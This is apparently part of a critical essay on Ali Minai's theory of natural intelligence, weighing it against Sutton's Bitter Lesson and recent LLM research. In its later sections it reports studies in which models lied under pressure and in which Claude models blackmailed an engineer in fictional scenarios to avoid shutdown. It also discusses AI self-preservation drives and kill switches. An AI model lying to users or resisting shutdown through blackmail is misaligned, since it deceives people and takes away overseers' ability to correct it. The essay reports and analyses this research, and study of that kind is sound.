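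LLMs provide a more direct test, since they have humanlike biases without having evolved. Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski gave them puzzles with a tempting wrong answer in *Human-like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Large Language Models but Disappeared in ChatGPT* (2023). In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people are inclined to say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. As models grew, they gave the tempting answer more often, until the ChatGPT models mostly got the puzzles right. At least some of these errors were evidently not necessary for greater ability.

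Other biases have persisted. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025) that LLMs preferred inaction to action in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. Most LLMs also leaned toward answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Cheung and colleagues think these biases come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Itay Itzhak and colleagues studied a different set of biases in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025). They swapped the later training data between models and found that the biases depended mostly on the original pretrained model.

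Minai could say that LLMs inherit evolution's shortcuts from text written by people, who evolved them. That is plausible for some biases, but not for a habit of saying "no" that people don't share. If LLMs do inherit the shortcuts this way, engineers don't need to build them in. Minai's point about emotion holds up better, because puzzles on a screen don't test how an animal's fear sets its priorities when it has no time to think.

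### The argument with Sutton

In his 2025 essay *Sweetening the Bitter Lesson*, Minai accepts much of Sutton's account of AI's history but draws a different conclusion from it. He argues that very capable complex systems need specific, varied structure, which engineers have tried and failed to design. Evolution has already found some that works, so he thinks AI researchers should borrow it.

Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* doesn't rule this out. It never mentions biology or neuroscience, and it criticizes the use of people's ideas about how to do a task. Chess researchers, for example, had tried to capture human understanding of the game before a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The essay even says that human knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", though in practice time spent on one is time not spent on the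 other.

Minai and Sutton still disagree about what to build in. Sutton lists "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries" among the things researchers shouldn't build in, since the world is too complex for their simple ideas about it. Animals seem to inherit machinery for at least the first of these, since rat pups already have working place cells when they first explore outside the nest. Minai would copy that kind of machinery, whereas Sutton would build in only general methods that can discover such things. Copying is still open to part of Sutton's objection, because researchers have to decide which features of the hippocampus matter, and their theories of the brain may be as misleading as their theories of chess.

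Minai and Sutton agree about animals more than their essays suggest. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, and called language a "small veneer". In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that AI agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from their own experience. Sutton goes further than Minai in denying that animals use supervised learning at all. A teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but can't tell the child how to move the muscles needed to say it. By 2026 Sutton was telling Sequoia Capital that animal learning was a source of "inspiration but not constraint", and that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends".

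Sutton does not regard LLMs as a simple triumph of the Bitter Lesson either. They absorb huge amounts of human knowledge as well as computation, and he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. He also told Patel that nothing in the standard training method makes a network generalize well, so researchers keep adjusting things until they find a version that does. In 2019, Brooks made the related complaint that human ingenuity had gone into designing the networks. If they are right, deep learning's success owes more to designed structure than people usually assume, which supports Minai's argument.

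The best reply to Minai is that learning at scale produces varied structure by itself. He partly grants this, and the evidence for it is good. The attention heads in an LLM, which move information between tokens, all start out with the same form. Catherine Olsson and colleagues showed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that training turns some of them into specialists that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, though no engineer assigned them that role.

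In image recognition, a good inductive bias can substitute for a great deal of data, but its advantage disappears once data is plentiful. Convolutional networks look for the same small patterns all over an image, a bias borrowed from biology. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), by Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues, compared them with transformers, which have much less built-in knowledge of images. When both trained on about 1.3 million images, the transformers were a few percentage points worse. With 14 million to 300 million, they caught up and moved ahead. This is a much stronger argument for biological structure in a robot that must learn from a few falls than in a system that can read most of the internet. LLMs complicate the contrast because their first stage of training gives them biases of their own, and they can then learn a new task from a few examples.

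### Brain-inspired designs and staged training

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations* (2020), Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues replaced the first layers of image-recognition networks with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex, based on measurements from primates. The new versions did 18% better than the originals on a combined test of corrupted images and images altered to fool the network, but were slightly less accurate on ordinary images.

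A more ambitious design shows how easily researchers can credit the wrong feature for a model's success. Guan Wang and colleagues based their *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) on the brain's use of different timescales, with a slow module for planning and a fast one for detail. It had only 27 million adjustable connections and trained on about 1,000 examples, yet it solved 40% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, which ask the solver to infer a rule from a few colored grids. The organization that runs the test then tested which parts of the model mattered. It found that a standard transformer of the same size did nearly as well, and that most of the benefit came from repeatedly refining the answer. Later that year, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau dropped the two-module hierarchy in *Less Is More* and scored 45% on the same test with a single network about a quarter of the size.

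One of Minai's complaints about deep learning has held up well. He wrote that learning uses up an artificial network's capacity to learn, whereas animals build on what they already know. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of image tasks in succession. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a linear model achieves. The networks kept their ability to learn when the researchers continually replaced a few little-used units with new random ones. This resembles the growth that Minai recommends, but it did not require copying a particular brain structure.

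The evidence for staged training is weaker than Minai implies in *Deep Intelligence*. He relies on a 1993 study by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman, whose small network learned complex sentences only when it began with simple ones or with a limited memory that grew. Douglas Rohde and David Plaut repeated the work in 1999 and found that starting small gave no advantage and could do harm. In *When Do Curricula Work?* (2021), Xiaoxia Wu, Ethan Dyer and Behnam Neyshabur tried thousands of orderings of training images. Going from easy to hard was no better than a random order on standard tests, though it helped when training time was short or the labels were unreliable.

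In the 2023 BabyLM Challenge, teams trained language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by early adolescence, or on at most 10 million. Ordering the text from simple to complex was the most popular approach, but it mostly failed to help. The winning team changed the network's architecture instead.

Development also changes the learner's senses, not just the order of its lessons. Newborns have blurry vision, and Lukas Vogelsang and colleagues suggested in *Potential Downside of High Initial Visual Acuity* (2018) that the blur is useful. A network they trained on blurred faces before sharp ones learned to use larger areas of the face and handled blur better than a network trained only on sharp faces. Hojin Jang and Frank Tong found in 2021 that the benefit held for faces but not for objects in general. In *Adopting a Human Developmental Visual Diet Yields Robust,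 Shape-Based AI Vision* (2025), Zejin Lu and colleagues simulated the gradual improvement of sharpness, contrast and color vision together. Their networks relied more on shape and less on texture, as people do, and handled distorted images better than networks trained in the usual way.

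## How the account judges today's AI systems

Minai applied his account to large language models within months of ChatGPT's release. In 2023 he judged ChatGPT "not very intelligent" in real terms but "quite intelligent" in a world of text. The two verdicts are consistent because he measures an agent's intelligence by how well it exploits its own environment, and ChatGPT could do a great deal with words but couldn't do a physical task like catching a fly.

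Minai also rejected two popular dismissals of LLMs. "Autocomplete" likens an LLM to the phone keyboard that suggests the next word. "Stochastic parrot", coined by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues in 2021, means a system that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. An LLM does produce text one token at a time, but neither phrase accounts for what the network must learn to choose those tokens well. In *Bounded Alignment*, his 2025 paper on AI safety, Minai writes that LLMs internalize the causal and logical relationships underlying grammar and meaning.

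In 2023, Minai also asked ChatGPT about three professors, one real and two he had invented. Apart from a statement that it has no information about the person, anything a model writes about an invented professor must be based on general information about professors. Researchers call such fabrications hallucinations. The test separates fluency from knowledge well, but only if the model can't check a source such as a university's website, as ChatGPT couldn't in its first months.

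By 2025 Minai accepted that LLMs model the world and think, though in an alien way. Their thinking is alien partly because they have no direct experience of what they discuss. Minai calls their knowledge of the physical world second-hand "book learning" and blames it for their failures on simple tasks. (The partial agreement between networks trained on text and on images suggests that text conveys more about the physical world than he allows.) LLMs also lack drives such as hunger and curiosity, which he considers the basis of agency. They have no lasting self, since one fixed network serves millions of separate conversations. They also don't grow up as they learn, since an LLM is already full size when it acquires most of its knowledge.

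The lack of drives is a more fundamental gap than the lack of lasting memory or staged training, because Minai's definition requires an intelligent agent to act on its own behalf. Developers can add a memory that persists between conversations, and the evidence that staged training makes a system more capable is weak.

### The predictions in late 2026

In *Deep Intelligence*, Minai predicted that deep learning would far surpass people at "very specific, extremely complex problems" but would lack the flexible general intelligence of even fairly simple animals.

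In mathematics, AI has reached the superhuman part of this forecast. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), a version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean was ready the next day. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, followed in November, also with AI. But Minai had also written that deep learning was severely limited in the symbolic processing needed for reasoning across domains. That criticism was reasonable in 2022 but is hard to maintain about systems that prove theorems like these.

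Research is a better test of flexibility than proving a single theorem, because it involves many kinds of task. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents, working unaided, completed an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Minai could cite this unevenness as a sign that the agents have no integrated grasp of their situation. But the overall rate doubled in seven months, even though the agents were not built like animals.

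Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes OpenAI's "automated research intern" as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. People still set its goals, so Minai would still call it a tool. His prediction looks doubtful if the test is versatility, but if the test is acting on one's own behalf, no amount of successful research could count against it.

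Robots suit the comparison with animals better. In 2025 Minai singled out vision-language-action models, which join an LLM to a system that predicts movements, as a key innovation. That April the company Physical Intelligence showed one of these models, π0.5, controlling a robot that cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data. This is real generalization by an embodied system, and the mainstream approach produced it. Still, people choose such a robot's tasks, charge it and rescue it when it gets stuck, whereas a mouse in the same kitchen finds its own food, avoids predators and raises young. No robot does all of that for itself, so Minai's forecast has held up on this point.

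### Whether a language model can lie

Minai claimed in 2025 that LLMs can't deliberately lie. A liar has to believe one thing and say another to mislead somebody, and a system with no self or purposes would seem to have neither the belief nor the intention. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) similarly argues that a lie requires knowledge of the truth, which language models don't have. On that view, only the organizations deploying the models could know the truth and have an interest in hiding it.

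Whether LLMs have beliefs is partly an empirical question. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether attributing beliefs to a model helps to predict what it will do. They used three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting social science experiments. For each of 500 cases per setting, they asked for 16 outputs, including probabilities, bets and yes-or-no decisions. They then tried to account for all 16 with a single number, *z*, the model's degree of belief. The probability of answering yes to decision *j* was

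$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where α and β determine how much belief the model needs before it says yes, and how abruptly it switches. If a model's answers were incoherent, no single number could reconstruct them. For the most capable models, a *z* estimated from some of the answers put the others in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Weaker models did much worse.

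This gives a fairly precise sense in which a capable model has a belief that its statements could contradict, though it doesn't show that LLMs believe things as people do, and every question concerned something with only two possible states. Smolin and Wilder also found that beliefs changed meaningfully while a model reasoned, so it can make sense to attribute a belief to one run of a model and not to the model as a whole. That fits Minai's doubts about a lasting self, but it fits less well with his May 2025 description of LLM output as "ballistic" and without deliberation.

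Models do contradict these beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy. The researchers gave each model a task that pressured it to say something false, for example about whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, then asked it neutral questions about the same fact. They counted a lie only if the neutral answers were consistent with each other and contradicted the earlier statement. Among ten leading models of the time, the share of cases with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computation were more accurate but no more honest. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o about its earlier statements, its reports of lying matched their classification 84% of the time.

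Evidence from inside a small model also suggests that lying and hallucinating are different processes, at least in that model. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues told the model to lie about the capital of Australia. Before it began its answer, while it was still processing the formatting markers after the question, its middle layers were producing candidates such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne". The researchers didn't find this use of the markers when the model told the truth. Switching off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to about the rate at which the model made ordinary mistakes.

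Minai's best remaining defense is that the models may not have intended to deceive. A user who asks for a false capital isn't deceived by getting one, and Ren and colleagues wrote the intent to mislead into their scenarios without checking whether the models had it. Many models were also role-playing. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that adopting a persona partly shifts a model's internal representation of what is true, so the model is neither plainly honest nor plainly deceptive.

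But people also lie for other people's purposes. A salesman who hides a fault because his manager told him to has lied to the customer, even if he gains nothing by it. A capable LLM in the same job can represent the fault, deny it and mislead the customer to make a sale. Minai's claim is too strong unless "deliberately" means "for reasons that are ultimately its own", a standard few people apply to salesmen.

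### Values as a veneer

The most important consequence of Minai's account for safety is that nobody can fully predict an intelligent agent. Its behavior emerges from its interaction with a changing world, and it keeps learning after its makers finish testing it, so good "factory settings" could wear away. Minai concludes that perfect alignment is impossible even in principle, and instead proposes "bounded alignment", by analogy with Herbert Simon's bounded rationality. Under bounded alignment, the agent's behavior should be acceptable almost always, to almost everyone it affects. He thinks we should expect no more of such an agent than of well-behaved people and trained animals.

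That standard is less reassuring for machines than for people. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day that affect somebody, and 99.9% of them are acceptable, it does one unacceptable thing a day. A million copies would do a million unacceptable things a day, and because they are copies, many might fail in the same situation at once. Minai lists easy replication among the ways AGI would differ from animals, but he doesn't adjust the standard for it.

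Minai criticizes developers for training a base model on a huge amount of text and only then teaching it to behave, which he compares to civilizing an adult raised by wolves. He thinks the result is a "thin veneer of civility" that may crack in unfamiliar situations. People instead learn values in stages, each suited to what they can understand and do at the time. A child who learns to avoid tantrums, for example, carries some of that restraint into adulthood. Minai wants AI systems to learn values in the same way, alongside everything else, until violating them becomes "mentally intolerable".

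Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published evidence on both sides. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied older Claude models that sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also gave ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them to about 1%. But training on cases so close to the test was the sort of superficial fix that Minai describes, because it didn't reduce misbehavior on separate audits.

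Other training had deeper effects. In one dataset, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Training on it matched the best result with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues found that such improvements persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. All of this training came after the base model had learned from ordinary text, so values added late aren't necessarily superficial.

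The wolf comparison may explain why. Unlike a child raised by wolves, who has never encountered human morality, a base model has been trained on an enormous amount of writing about it, along with plenty of cruelty and science fiction about murderous computers. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that in unfamiliar situations the model falls back on how AIs behave in its training text. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A small amount of good training may therefore work by drawing on values already present in that text.

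Success of this kind isn't yet typical. Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Minai's diagnosis therefore fits much of current practice, although the work of Kutasov and colleagues suggests the weakness may be avoidable.

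His proposed remedy also has some support, since the order of training evidently matters. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Tomasz Korbak and colleagues labeled text as good or bad from the start of training, which reduced unwanted output more than ordinary training followed by correction. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on text about their intended values after the main training but before alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could then end up with different values, depending on the text used in that earlier stage. Neither experiment gave a model anything like a childhood, in which its values grew more complex as its abilities did. Minai's full proposal would be much harder to test because it requires a system that develops.

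### Natural AI and safe AI

Minai thinks true intelligence needs embodiment and autonomy. In his April 2023 essay, *Thinking Through the Risks of AI*, he argues that these same traits would make AI dangerous. An autonomous machine could act for itself, whereas a chatbot with no body or aims can do harm mainly through the people who use it. If he is right on both points, his research program leads toward the most dangerous kind of AI. Minai acknowledges this danger in the closing lines of *Deep Intelligence*, saying that a sufficiently complex system with natural intelligence "may even be dangerous".

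By 2025 Minai had turned this into a general trade-off between safety attributes, such as obedience and honesty, and performance attributes, such as autonomy, creativity and lifelong learning. He argues that even a robot waiter would need all of the performance attributes, because nobody can tell it in advance what to do about every spill or angry customer. Those abilities would also let it deceive, disobey and cause harm.

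The argument conflates the ability to do harm with the inclination to do it. Most adults could poison a colleague's coffee, but almost none want to. Ren and colleagues also distinguish capabilities from propensities, and the leading models they tested differed widely in how often they lied, so greater ability need not reduce honesty by a fixed amount. Minai makes a stronger case when he says that no one can guarantee good behavior from a very capable agent in every situation.

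His claim that useful agents must have motives of their own also looks weaker now. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for each human day, even though people supply their goals. Society might get much of the benefit of AGI from such tools. They could still be dangerous, since the Claude models that resorted to blackmail had no evolved fear of death.

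Minai responds to the tension by proposing to make AI more natural, so that people and machines can understand each other. He points out that we have some idea why a bee stings or a tiger stalks its prey, because we share needs and ancestors with them. An AI with alien senses and motives would be much harder to understand. He suggests building a limited number of well-understood types of AI, comparable to species, and giving them innate traits that limit misbehavior or expose it early.

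This could make dangerous behavior easier to foresee, but it wouldn't make the behavior less dangerous. The natural design might even introduce such behavior, since Minai says that any generally intelligent agent needs a drive for self-preservation, which gives rise to other drives, including dominance-seeking.

Minai's most promising solution is that engineers could make machines less competitive than animals, because machines don't descend from ancestors that won contests for food and mates. Domestication suggests that competitiveness can be changed even in animals. When Dmitri Belyaev's team in Siberia bred foxes for tameness, some were seeking out human company within several generations. But Minai also expects millions or billions of agents that can copy and modify themselves. Evolution would then begin again, because the agents that compete hardest for computing power would tend to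 become more common.

Developers would therefore have to decide which drives to leave out before releasing the agents. Minai thinks kill switches would be futile against independent agents loose in the world, and he ends his paper with a choice between living with the risk and hoping that true AGI never arrives. But the most powerful systems of 2026 still run mostly in data centers, where their makers can retrain or withdraw them, and that leaves room for a third course. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.
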